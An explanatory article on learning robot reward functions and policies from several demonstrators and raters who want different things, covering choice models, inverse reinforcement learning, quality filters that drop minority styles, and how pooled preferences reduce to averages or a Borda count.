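# Learning robot objectives from demonstrators and raters who want different things

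## What the robot has to learn, and from whom

In robot learning from people, a robot learns a task from human examples and judgements instead of a hand-written program. Engineers use this approach when they can recognise good behaviour but cannot easily specify it. Most methods assume one teacher, or several who all want the same thing, and that assumption fails in ordinary settings. In *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021), pairs of people ranked clips of a robot at work. The paper gives the example of a robot that has to put a banana on one of three shelves. Fruit usually goes on the middle shelf, but that shelf is full, and adding the banana may knock something off. The top shelf has some space but holds cooked meals, and the bottom shelf has plenty of space but holds toys.

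Suppose one teacher wants the top shelf and the other wants the bottom one, and neither is mistaken. A robot that averaged their hand heights would reach for the middle shelf, the one place where fruit is likely to fall.

### Trajectories, rewards and two kinds of teacher

A robot is always in some state (the position of its joints and of the things around it) and takes some action (a motor command). A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt at a task. A policy is the rule by which the robot picks an action in each situation. A reward function is a rule that scores states and actions. Engineers use it to represent what a person wants, so a trajectory that suits the person better gets a higher total. It is a modelling device, since people don't have such a function in their heads. It is usually a weighted sum of measurable features of a trajectory, chosen by the engineer,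 with each weight representing how much the person cares about that feature. Myers and colleagues use the same features for everybody and a separate set of weights for each person.

The robot gets evidence about those weights from two kinds of teacher. A demonstrator shows it how to do the task by guiding the arm by hand, steering it remotely or doing the task in view of the robot. A rater judges the robot's trajectories by labelling them, comparing them in pairs or ranking several. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) adds corrections, in which a person pushes or twists the moving arm to fix part of its motion. Moving an arm with many joints is awkward, although demonstrations seem to provide more information than ratings. Myers and colleagues argue that people often fail to demonstrate what they prefer but can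 compare two finished trajectories fairly reliably.

### A cup and two users

*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot arm that carries a coffee mug from a cabinet down to a table while a person sits nearby. The person may want the mug more upright, or lower over the table. The researchers define the reward as a weighted sum of features on a scale from 0 to 1, and note that the weights differ between users and can change from task to task or even day to day.

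We can reduce that scene to three paths and two features, speed and clearance (how far the arm stays from the seated person). User 1 wants the cup quickly and does not mind the arm passing close by, so user 1's weights on speed and clearance are (1, 0). User 2 wants the arm to keep its distance and is happy to wait, so user 2's weights are (0, 1).

| Path | Speed | Clearance | Reward for user 1 | Reward for user 2 |
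|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Middle | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Wide | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

These numbers don't come from an experiment, and real people care about more than two things, but this example is enough to work through the main ideas by hand.

### How choices reveal a reward

A demonstration carries information about a reward only if something connects the two. The obvious link is that people always do whatever scores best for them. It fails the first time somebody's hand slips, because a single odd trajectory would then rule out the true reward altogether. So researchers let people err, and assume that they err less often when the error costs more. In the standard form, the probability that a person takes action a in state s is

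P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over every action a′ open to the person in s. Q(s, a) is the value of the action: the total reward to expect from taking it and then carrying on well, usually with some discount on later rewards. The number β sets how closely choices follow value. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the person almost always takes the best one. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, set β to 0.5.

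The rule also applies to whole trajectories, with total reward in place of Q. At β = 5, user 1 would take the close path about 81% of the time, the middle path 18% and the wide path about 0.5%. At β = 1, the split is roughly 47%, 35% and 17%, which is not so far from choosing at random.

Raters who compare two trajectories need only the two-option version, the Bradley-Terry model. The probability that a rater prefers trajectory A to trajectory B is

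P(A over B) = exp(β r(A)) / (exp(β r(A)) + exp(β r(B))),

where r is the total reward of each. Only the difference between the two rewards matters. With β = 5 again, user 1 prefers the close path to the wide one 99% of the time but prefers it to the middle one only 82% of the time. A rater with perfectly stable wishes will therefore still give inconsistent answers about near-ties, and an engineer who reads every inconsistency as a difference of opinion will find far too many opinions.

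Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that the trajectory rule and the comparison rule are the same formula applied to different sets of options. A rater chooses between the two trajectories shown, while a demonstrator implicitly chooses from every trajectory he or she could have shown. The engineer cannot see this second set and has to guess it, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to a wrong reward.

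*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) derives the exponential rule by assuming that people perceive the worth of each option with random noise from a Gumbel distribution, then take whichever looks best. Jeon and colleagues derive it instead from a person who settles for something close to the best. Under either derivation, the rule satisfies Luce's axiom, meaning that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. This is reasonable for a handful of distinct goods but much more doubtful for paths through space, where every path has endless near-copies. Adding a second close path to the cup example, a centimetre from the first, raises user 1's predicted probability of passing close from 81% to 90%, although user 1's preferences have not changed. In *LESS is More*, Bobu (2020) objected to the rule for this reason and proposed a version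 that takes the distance between trajectories into account. It matched people's behaviour better in a user study and gave more accurate inferences in toy problems.

### Recovering the reward or copying the motion

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) inverts the choice model by searching for the reward function that would make the given trajectories likely. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues illustrate this with a demonstrator who crosses a five-by-five grid to a goal, avoiding the puddles. This path is most probable if the goal has a high reward and puddles have a lower reward than dry ground, so their algorithm returns that reward function, even though the demonstrator could have happened to take this path from among many equally short ones.

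The answer is rarely unique, because infinitely many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. Suppose user 1 always takes the best path available and demonstrates the close path. Weights of (1, 0) explain the choice, but so do weights of (1, 0.4), which give the close path a score of 1, the middle one 0.98 and the wide one 0.4. With a speed weight of 1, any clearance weight below 3/7 makes the close path the best. A comparison usually rules out fewer reward functions. If a rater prefers the close path to the wide one, that shows only that speed counts for more than clearance.

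Imitation learning trains a policy to copy the demonstrated actions without using a reward. Its most basic form, behavioural cloning, fits the probability of each action in each state directly to the data. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead searches for a reward whose near-optimal policy reproduces the expert's behaviour. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formally defines both. Cloning is simpler, and the engineer doesn't have to decide what a reward should contain.

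The case for the longer route is that a learned reward can be used in new situations. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) starts from the idea that a robot with the expert's reward can use it to plan in an environment where the expert never demonstrated anything. If the chair is moved to the other side of the table, a copied close path may run into the person sitting there, whereas an arm with weights for speed and clearance can plan a new path. Losey and colleagues make the same argument for corrections. When someone pushes the arm nearer to one table, it also moves nearer to a second table.

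The ambiguity also carries over to new rooms. Suppose that in the new room the middle path scores (0.8, 0.8), while the other two score as before. An arm with weights (1, 0) still goes close. An arm with weights (1, 0.4) now takes the middle path, which scores 1.12 against 1 for the close path. User 1's original demonstration was the best choice under both sets of weights, so it cannot by itself show which path user 1 would want here.

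*Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) defines a vision-language-action model as a system that takes images and an instruction in ordinary language and directly produces control commands for a robot. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's most capable pre-trained model of this kind. Developers usually fine-tune a pre-trained model on expert demonstrations of their own task, so it still matters who gives those demonstrations.

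### A compromise, a family of objectives, or a question

When both users teach the same arm, the engineer can give them a single compromise objective, keep a family of objectives, or have the robot defer.

A compromise gives each person's wishes some weight and produces one behaviour for all. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, name two common ways to combine people's rewards: add them up, or maximise the reward of whoever gets the least. In the cup example, both methods choose the middle path. Its total reward is 1.4, compared with 1 for the close path and 1 for the wide path, and it is the only path that leaves nobody with zero. Compromise works less well in the banana example, where the only option between the top and bottom shelves is the crowded middle shelf, which neither teacher asked for.

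A family of objectives keeps user 1's objective separate from user 2's, so each can have the path worth 1 to them. But the engineer must learn more weights from the same data, and the robot must work out each time which objective applies. Sorting the data by person will not always separate the objectives, because an objective may depend more on the occasion than on the person. Myers and colleagues point out that a usually timid driver may drive aggressively when late, and Babeş-Vroman and colleagues describe a driver who wants a safe trip to the shop one day and a fast trip to a meeting the next.

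A robot defers when it waits, asks, or hands the choice to a person instead of acting on its own estimate. In one setting that Fickinger and colleagues analyse, the robot can either act itself or pick one of the humans to act in each round. Deferring takes people's time and attention, so a robot arm that stops for instructions over every cup of coffee isn't much help.

### One unknown user, or two users who disagree

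Which of these is reasonable depends on who is at the table and what the robot knows about them, which is easy to miss in the arithmetic. There may be one person, and the robot cannot tell whether it is user 1 or user 2. Or both users may be there, and the robot knows exactly what each one wants.

In the single-person case, let p be the probability that the person is user 1. The expected reward is p for the close path, 1 − p for the wide path and 0.7 for the middle path. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues show that the best policy in such a case is optimal for the probability-weighted average of the possible reward functions. So the arm should take the middle path when p is between 0.3 and 0.7, and otherwise take the path that the more likely user prefers. The best path can change as evidence changes p. If p starts at 0.5 and the person guides the arm along the close path, p rises to about 0.99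 under the choice rule with β = 5. If the person guides it along the middle path, p stays at 0.5, since both users choose that path equally often. The robot can also ask the person, and then take a path with reward 1 instead of 0.7.

With both users in the room and equal weight on each, the calculation looks the same and the arm again takes the middle path. But the 0.5 is now a share of influence that somebody chose, rather than a belief about a fact. More demonstrations will not correct it, and even if the robot knew both users perfectly, it could not find a path here worth more than 0.7 to each. Asking the users can still help, though for a different reason: they may take turns, or user 1 may agree to wait after learning that the arm makes user 2 nervous.

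Disagreement in the training data does not show whether the robot will have to serve the people who disagree at the same time. A household arm might learn from two people but only ever serve one at a time, while an assistive robot may have to serve both at once. In *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025) consider a robot that assesses an older adult's frailty while a caregiver also has views on what it should do, such as whether to repeat a test that the older person does not feel safe doing. They count it as a conflict when one user prefers an option that another rejects, or when each of two users prefers something the other does not. If one person has a preference and the rest are indifferent, there is no conflict. When the arguments on both sides are exactly balanced, the robot can ask the users for more.

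Conflict can also give users a reason to mislead the robot. A lone user gains nothing by doing so, but a user who knows that the robot will combine their wishes with someone else's might. If the arm added up the weights that people reported, user 1 could claim (3, 0) instead of (1, 0), and the close path would total 3 against 2.8 for the middle one. Fickinger and colleagues found that people can have a similar incentive when they teach by demonstration. They simulated a robot that pooled the trajectories of two people in a small grid world and inferred one reward from them. A person did best by demonstrating the path they preferred when paired with one partner, but did better by demonstrating a different path when paired with another.

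## Telling different aims from different skill, habit and error

In the cup example we knew both users' weights, but an engineer working from recordings has only the motions. Suppose one person's demonstrations pass the mug about 20 centimetres from the chair and another's pass it at about 40. The second person may want the arm to stay farther from the chair. They may also be new to the controls and swing wide, have worked at a different table that day, or have misjudged the gap. The engineer has to find out which explanation is right, because each calls for treating the data differently.

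| Cause | What it looks like in the data | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Different aims | Each person repeats their own choice, and people differ on the same item | Separate the data |
| Different skill | Everyone heads for the same result, but some take longer, hesitate or miss the grasp | Filter out or down-weight the weak attempts |
| Different circumstances | The same person behaves differently when the room, equipment or instructions change | Add the circumstance to the model's inputs |
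| Mistakes | A person contradicts their own earlier answer, with no pattern | Average over repeats |

Confusing aims with mistakes probably does the most harm, because they call for opposite remedies. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) makes the same distinction for labelling tasks in general, treating disagreement as noise if it comes from inattention, unclear guidelines or error, and as signal if the task requires annotators to draw on their own beliefs and experiences.

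Real recordings mix several causes of variation. *TRIP-Bag* (2026) describes a portable kit for steering a pair of robot arms. When one person did the same egg-splitting task in several places, the point where the two arms met shifted, largely because the height and position of the kit changed the person's posture. When several people did the task in one place with identical settings, the arms met in a distinct zone for each person. An engineer who had recorded each person only in their own kitchen could not have separated the effect of the person from the effect of the place.

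Habit is hard to tell from an aim because both are consistent within a person and vary between people. *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning* (Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2022) describes two people fitting a nut onto a peg. One moves across the table and then down, and the other moves down and then across. Neither seems to care about the order, and the researchers treat the difference as a subconscious choice. No statistic on the trajectories will separate such a habit from a real preference, but the engineer can ask each person to do it the other way and see whether they mind.

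### An agreement test for two raters

With ratings, some of this reduces to arithmetic. Show two raters the same pairs of trajectories, several times over, and note each rater's majority answer to each pair. Suppose each gives their own majority answer 90% of the time, with independent slips. If they share one objective, their majority answers coincide, so they agree when both give that answer or both slip:

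0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

If their majority answers were opposite on every pair, they would agree only when exactly one of them slipped, which happens 18% of the time. In between, if the majority answers coincide on a fraction q of the pairs, the expected agreement is

A = 0.82q + 0.18(1 − q) = 0.18 + 0.64q.

Observed agreement near 50% therefore gives q near 0.5. The two people answer carefully but agree no more often than chance, and the natural explanation is that they have different aims. The repeats have already ruled out random clicking, which would also produce 50% agreement.

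Few raters will judge every pair many times, but showing each pair twice is enough to measure a rater's consistency. A rater who gives the majority answer 90% of the time matches their own earlier answer 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82). By the same calculation, two equally careful raters with the same objective should agree with each other about as often as each agrees with themselves.

Low agreement between raters is weaker evidence that they want different things if a single rater is just as inconsistent over time. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), a study from outside robotics, people sorted camera frames by visibility, and pairs of labellers gave exactly the same label only 47% of the time. When the reference annotator relabelled 232 frames after three months, only 46% of the labels stayed the same. The comparison is rough because the two counts did not use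 the same frames, and chance agreement with five labels is not 50%. Among the frames that the annotator gave a visibility grade both times, 89% stayed in the same coarser group, good or poor. It is therefore worth asking raters a coarser question before concluding that they want different things.

For the test to work, the repeated pairs have to be as hard as the pairs used to compare the raters. With β = 5, user 1 of the cup example would match their own earlier answer 99% of the time when choosing between the close path and the wide one, but only about 70% of the time when choosing between the close path and the middle one. An engineer who repeats only easy pairs will mistake ordinary inconsistency on the hard ones for a difference of opinion.

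Small samples are also unreliable. A rater who is 90% consistent matches all of five repeated answers only 37% of the time, and a rater who clicks at random matches at least four of the five 19% of the time. A few dozen pairs will usually distinguish 82% agreement from 50%, but a narrower conflict needs more pairs. If two raters want the same thing on 90 pairs that depend on keeping the mug upright, and opposite things on ten pairs that depend on clearance, their expected agreement is 76%. It would take roughly 150 pairs to tell that from 82% with much confidence. It is better to compute agreement separately for the clearance pairs, where it should drop to about 18%.

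Even a clear disagreement between raters leaves its cause open. A rater who has misread the instructions and consistently picks the worse trajectory looks just like someone with the opposite aim. Raters may also disagree because they watched the robot through different interfaces. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025) showed 31 people 25 comparisons of a robot driving past a person. Each participant saw the same 25 in virtual reality, in overhead video and in first-person video. The researchers report significant differences between the interfaces in how consistent the preferences were and in the policies that resulted.

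### What data from several operators look like

Much of the evidence on demonstrations comes from robomimic, a set of manipulation tasks and recordings. For *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) had six people steer simulated arms remotely. Two were experienced operators, two were adequate and two were inexperienced, and each gave 50 demonstrations per task. The less skilled operators took longer to finish, and the researchers list noisy movement and missed grasps among the usual signs of low skill.

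The results don't clearly support the natural remedy of discarding the novices' data. In one task, the arm has to pick up a square nut and place it on a rod. The researchers trained policies by plain behavioural cloning and by a version with a memory of recent observations.

| Training data for the square nut | Success, plain cloning | Success, cloning with memory |
|---|---|---|
| 100 demonstrations, experienced operators | 58.7% | 66.0% |
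| 100 demonstrations, inexperienced operators | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| Both sets together | 46.7% | 73.3% |

The novices' data harmed one learner and helped the other. Even so, the learner with memory succeeded 84.0% of the time when trained on 200 demonstrations from one experienced operator, but 78.0% when trained on 300 from all six operators. Mandlekar and colleagues attribute the lower rate to weak demonstrations and to people solving the task in different ways.

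Gandhi and colleagues measured the second of these effects more directly. They trained a base policy on 50 square-nut demonstrations from one proficient operator, which succeeded 38.7% of the time. Adding one operator's data raised that to 54.3%, and adding another's lowered it to 27.3%. They then scored each new action by how far it lay from what the base policy would have done. In a state that the base policy knows well, the score is

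1 − min(d² / λ, 1),

where d is the distance between the demonstrated and the predicted action and λ is a threshold. In an unfamiliar state every action scores 1, because there any example is useful. When they removed the low-scoring actions, success rose to 61.0% with the first operator's data and 37.3% with the second's, which is about where the base policy started.

They also tried coaching the demonstrators instead of changing the data. Four participants taught a real robot arm to slide a fried egg from a pan onto a plate, which the base policy did successfully 60% of the time. The base operator had always tipped the pan forward. Some participants tipped it sideways, and adding their unguided demonstrations cut average success to 30%. The participants then watched examples of the base operator's style and got live feedback on their own motions, and success with the new demonstrations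 rose to 85%. Four people is a very small sample, but the effect is large.

This is an easy fix when teachers differ only in habit, but a bad one when they differ in aims. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which arises because their method treats the preferences in the first dataset as the truth. In their example, a robot that first learned to pour cereal before milk would steer every later teacher towards pouring cereal first, whatever that teacher wanted.

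None of these experiments was designed to study conflicting aims. All six robomimic operators were trying to put the nut on the rod. The datasets are good evidence about skill and habit, but a method that does well on them may still fail when two people want different things.

### Whether quality filters remove minority preferences

Engineers have good reasons to remove variation from demonstrations. In *Geometric Entropy* (2026), variety in the shape of demonstrated paths improved a policy up to a point and then made it worse, and with larger datasets, more consistent demonstrations worked better. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) found that differences in speed between experts can interfere with policy learning, and that removing them improved performance substantially. But people also have preferences about speed, which makes up half of the reward in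 the cup example.

Most filters need a definition of quality. *Learning to Discern* (Kuhar, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) learned one from robomimic's square-nut demonstrations, which were labelled good, okay or bad. The program cuts each demonstration into segments, learns from the labels to score them, and keeps the demonstrations with the most good segments. In a test on operators who were not in its training data, it chose 50 demonstrations, of which 39 were good, compared with 18 in a random selection. A policy trained on the program's selection succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 20% for the random selection and 46% for a perfect one.

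In that test, the researchers put different operators in the training and test halves. Robomimic has two operators at each skill level, so all 50 "good" demonstrations in the test half must have come from one person. Choosing for quality therefore also meant choosing that person's way of working, and the results can't be used to separate the two. Kuhar and colleagues acknowledge that the line between high and low quality blurs with the demonstrator's style.

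Simple filters have the same problem in plainer form. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CuraEval*, examined a published score that sums the power spectrum of the arm's positions, with low values supposed to mark good demonstrations. They showed that for a demonstration with T time steps and positions x(t), the score equals

W = T Σ ‖x(t)‖².

W does not depend on the order of the positions, so it does not measure how smooth a motion is. Within a task the average squared position hardly varies, so W is roughly proportional to the square of the duration, T². On the square nut task, the rank correlation between W and duration was 0.999.

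When Xu and colleagues kept the shortest quarter of the 300 square-nut demonstrations, 60 of the 75 they kept came from the higher-skill operators and three from the lower-skill ones. An engineer would want this result if slowness meant clumsiness, but user 2 in the cup example is slow on purpose. If each user gave 50 demonstrations and the engineer kept the shortest half, the arm would learn almost entirely from user 1.

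The gain may not be worth that risk. Xu and colleagues used Diffusion Policy, a newer form of imitation learning that can represent several ways of acting in the same state. Trained on all 300 demonstrations, it succeeded on 79.7% of attempts, compared with 76.5% on the shortest half and 70.7% on a random half. No filtered set did significantly better than the full set, although the error margins do not rule out a useful gain. The results also depended on how they tested. When they took each run's best checkpoint over 50 trials, keeping the shortest three quarters seemed to raise success from 76.7% to 86.7%. With the final checkpoint and 200 trials, the same training seeds gave 80.5% for the full set and 79.5% for the filtered set. Mandlekar and colleagues also reported best checkpoints, so small differences in their figures may not be real.

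Another approach scores a demonstration by its effect on the robot. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) runs the trained policy repeatedly and records its successes and failures. It then estimates how the success rate would change if a given demonstration counted slightly more in training, and drops the demonstrations that would lower it. In one experiment, a real arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. Two thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin, and one third picked it up and placed it. At test time the researchers secretly changed how the weight was distributed in the bin, so that sliding became unreliable. The original policy always slid the bin and failed every time. After selection with CUPID, policies succeeded 84% to 88% of the time. Two filters that used a general quality score did much worse, because they gave the pick-and-place demonstrations lower scores for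 their more varied motions, even though pick-and-place was the method that worked.

This is the clearest evidence that a quality filter can remove a minority's way of doing a task. The evidence is about methods, and nobody asked the demonstrators which method they preferred, so extending it to preferences is an inference. The inference seems safe, because a filter that penalises unusual motion does so regardless of why the motion is unusual.

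Scoring by success does not protect preferences either. If both ways of moving the bin had worked, CUPID would have had no reason to keep the one that somebody liked. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) describes an operator who picks up a spoon by the edge of its head. The robot may not be able to copy that grip reliably, so there is a case for removing the demonstration, whatever the operator's reason for the grip. *Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation* (2026) does this kind of selection without trial runs. It scores candidates from a pre-trained policy's own errors, and it matched the success rates of performance-based methods on three benchmarks. It treats a candidate as useful if its action matches that of the target task and as harmful otherwise, so whoever supplies the target examples also sets the style.

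Filtering raters can lead to the same mistake. For *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking* (2025), Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues asked people to score videos of robots moving among people. Every survey contained 15 control questions, five of them shown twice. The researchers dropped eight raters who contradicted themselves badly and six who strayed too far from the average opinion, leaving 22. Dropping the self-contradictory raters removes noise. Dropping raters for unusual opinions is defensible when the goal is a single shared metric, as it was here, but it would be a mistake in a study of whether people differ. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) instead gives all participants the same 20 scenarios and weights each person's answers in proportion to their estimated consistency, which is meant to reduce noise while keeping individual differences.

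One precaution when filtering demonstrations is to rank each person's attempts only against that person's other attempts, which removes the clumsiest ones and keeps everyone represented. Xu and colleagues did not test such a rule, and it would keep more weak data from novices, but the robomimic results suggest that a learner with memory can handle such data. After any filter, it is easy to count how many demonstrations each person has left.

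### When people demonstrate one thing and prefer another

So far, a demonstrator's consistent behavior has counted as good evidence of what they want. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 15 students in a driving simulator. The students first drove a course. In a later session, they rode as passengers through parts of it in four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. They did not know that one of the styles was theirs, and the researchers had changed the scenery and smoothed the steering to disguise it.

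Nine of the 15 students preferred a driving style other than their own on at least one task. Overall, the students wanted the car to drive significantly more defensively than they had. But the difference was significant on only two of the four tasks, and on one task the average choice was more aggressive than the students' own driving.

On each task, 80% to 93% of the students preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, and preferred and perceived style correlated at 0.86. But 46% to 67% misidentified their own style, and perceived and actual style correlated at only 0.40. One student, riding along with a recording of their own driving, complained that the car left more room than they would have.

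This study was small, gave no sensation of motion and offered only four styles, so it shows which of those styles people liked best, not what they would ideally want. A later survey of 352 people found a similar preference. Most wanted a self-driving car that behaves like a less aggressive version of themselves, according to Insurance Journal's *Users Want Self-Driving Vehicles That Drive Like They Do, Sort of* (2021). Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* reports that people who already trusted the technology instead wanted a car that matched their own driving. If trust explains this difference, the gap between how people drive and how they want the car to drive may shrink as they get used to it, though a single survey cannot show that.

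It is unclear whether the gap is as large for robot arms, but the same reason applies. Sitting beside a moving arm feels different from steering it, just as being driven feels different from driving. User 1 might move the mug quickly past their own elbow by remote control and still flinch when the arm does it unprompted. Inverse reinforcement learning on user 1's demonstrations would recover the weights that explain how user 1 steers, which may not be the weights user 1 wants the arm to have.

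### What to record at collection

An engineer who has kept only the trajectories cannot run most of these checks. Every demonstration and rating needs a code for the person who gave it and a record of their experience with the equipment, so that the engineer can compare demonstrations and ratings from the same person.

Each rating or demonstration needs a separate record of its context. Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues propose a format in which each rating consists of a trajectory, a context and a score, so people can judge the same fast pass down a corridor once as an urgent medical delivery and once as a trip back to the charger. For demonstrations, the context to record is the table height, the control device, the camera view, the exact instructions and whether the person was in a hurry.

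The engineer also needs everyone to do some of the same items, and each person to do some items twice, far enough apart that they don't remember their first answer. Twenty repeated comparisons are much better than five. With twenty, a rater who picks the option they prefer 90% of the time should give the same answer twice on about 16, and one who clicks at random on about ten. Demonstrators should likewise repeat the task from the same starting position.

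Finally, demonstrators can act as raters for a few minutes. The engineer shows each person unlabelled replays of their own attempt and several others, and asks which one they would want the robot to use. If they pick someone else's, the engineer should not treat their demonstrations as a record of what they want.

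## Fitting one objective to everyone

Pooling means training on everyone's data as if one person had produced it. An engineer who merges the recordings and runs a standard method is pooling, often without deciding to. The outcome depends heavily on what the method averages.

### Averaging motions

The simplest kind of behavioural cloning is regression. A network predicts one action for each state, and training penalises the squared distance between its prediction and each demonstrated action. If two people act differently in the same state, the mean of their actions has the smallest penalty. If they carry the mug past a chair at distances of 20 and 40 centimetres, the mean is 30 centimetres, which is probably acceptable to both. But if one passes to the left of the chair and the other to the right, the mean path would hit the person sitting in it.

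In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) built four small navigation tasks with demonstrations of between two and 16 distinct routes around obstacles. On all four, the regression policy followed the average route and never succeeded. The test was harsh because the policy had to commit to 60 steps from a single starting image. A policy that receives new images as it moves may drift slightly to the left and then follow the left-hand demonstrations. But regression also failed every time on a real surgical robot, where the demonstrations showed two ways to grasp a piece of tissue. Another policy lost one of the two ways during training and still succeeded 85% of the time. A policy can therefore drop one teacher's method and still do the task, but this fails a teacher who cared about that method.

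It is less clear how often this happens in practice. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) compared regression with generative policies, which learn a distribution of actions and sample from it, on 28 benchmarks. With the same network architecture, the two did about equally well on most tasks. The researchers also replaced the generative policy's sampled action with the mean of 64 samples, which should ruin a policy that has learned several distinct ways of acting. Success fell only from 97% to 95% on one task, from 99% to 97% on another and from 80% to 76% on a third. But *Action-to-Action Flow Matching* (2026) reports that a regression policy coped much worse than a generative one on a box-closing task when the surroundings changed.

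These benchmarks are a weak test of learning from teachers who disagree, because they contain so little disagreement. Datres and colleagues estimated how many distinct ways of acting each dataset contains in a typical state. The estimates were between 1.0 and 1.2 for five standard simulation benchmarks, and about 2.3 for the tissue data over the longer of two time horizons. A good regression score on a benchmark where everybody acts the same way is little evidence that regression will work when teachers pass the chair on different sides.

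A generative policy avoids the chair, but it doesn't choose its path based on which user it is serving. Trained on equal numbers of close and wide paths in the cup example, it would take each kind about half the time. Each user would then get an average reward of 0.5, less than the 0.7 that the middle path gives them both.

### Averaging rewards

Averaging rewards means estimating what each person wants and choosing the path with the best average score. In the cup example this again picks the middle path, with a mean of 0.7 against 0.5 for the other two. The robot considers only paths it can follow, so a compromise never requires driving through a chair.

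A single fitted objective may still ignore somebody. If the middle path scored (0.4, 0.4), say because the table edge forces the arm to slow down there, its average would be 0.4 and the best choice would be the close path or the wide one. Either choice gives one user everything and the other nothing. With equal weights the two paths tie, and a few extra demonstrations from user 1 would make the robot choose the close path every time. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives a similar example with three groups of nearly equal size, each with its own favourite action. A robot that maximises one fitted reward would always take the same action because of a tiny imbalance between the groups. The paper's alternative takes each action about a third of the time.

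The weights in the average usually depend on how much data each person or group supplied. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) shows that fitting one reward to several groups' comparisons weights each group by its share of the data, which can make the reward serve some groups much better than others. Similarly, a person who gave 80 demonstrations can count four times as much as one who gave 20, although nobody chose that weighting.

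There is also a trap in the order of the steps. An engineer could estimate each user's reward separately and average them, or could pool the demonstrations and fit one reward. These sound alike, but they can give opposite answers. Fickinger and colleagues show that the most likely single reward, under the exponential choice rule with a weighted sum of features, is the one whose expected features equal the average features of the demonstrations:

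E[φ(τ)] = (φ(τ₁) + … + φ(τ_N)) / N,

where φ(τ) lists the features of trajectory τ, and N is the number of demonstrations.

Suppose user 1 demonstrates the close path and user 2 the wide one. The average features are (0.5, 0.5). The middle path has 0.7 on both features, so any chance of taking it would push the expected sum of the two features above 1. The fit can match the data only by ruling out the middle path, which it does by making both weights very negative, even though each user likes one of the features.

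Realistic noise reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. At β = 5, each user takes the middle path 18% of the time, and the fitted weights are still about −0.4 each. The weights turn positive only if users take the middle path more than a third of the time, as they would at β = 1. The underlying problem is that the best compromise may be something no teacher would demonstrate. Fickinger and colleagues describe a case where two people value three actions at (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6). The second action has the highest total value, but neither person would choose it.

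### Comparisons and the Borda count

Comparisons at least let raters give an opinion on the middle path. But a standard preference model doesn't take the rater's identity as an input, so it gives each trajectory one score for everybody. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context, which can also include the time of day or how a rater read the instructions. They proved that under hidden context, the fitted scores rank the options by Borda count, a voting rule.

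In a Borda election with three candidates, each voter gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their last. In preference learning, the Borda count of a trajectory is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other trajectories.

The reason is visible in the equation that the best-fitting scores satisfy. Let û(a) be the fitted score of trajectory a, and p(a, c) the share of raters who prefer a to c. Bradley-Terry training adjusts the scores until, for every a,

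Σ σ(û(a) − û(c)) = Σ p(a, c),

where both sums run over the other trajectories c, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns a difference in score into a predicted probability of winning. (A small penalty that keeps the scores finite is left out here.) The left side is the number of wins that the model predicts for a, and the right side is the number it actually gets. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so a trajectory that wins more often overall must end up with a higher score. Whom it beats, and by how much each rater cares, drops out.

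The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give any score to any trajectory. It also assumes that each rater picks whichever option is worth more to them, given the hidden context, and is equally likely to pick either when they tie. Raters can make random mistakes, which are treated as part of the hidden context.

Suppose five raters judge three trajectories, and we can see their utilities, meaning how much each outcome is worth to them.

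| Trajectory | Utility for each of three raters | Utility for each of two raters | Borda points | Mean utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.8 | 6 | 0.92 |
| B | 0.2 | 1 | 7 | 0.52 |
| C | 0 | 0.9 | 2 | 0.36 |

B wins by 7 points to 6, even though three of the five raters prefer A to B, A has by far the higher mean utility, and every rater gives A at least 0.8. B wins because nobody ranks it last. The three raters who prefer A think B is terrible but still rank it second, while the other two rank A last although they like it almost as much as B. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the Borda count's tendency to favour consensus options and smooth over sharp disagreement, and suggests that this helps explain why some trained models feel like a safe average.

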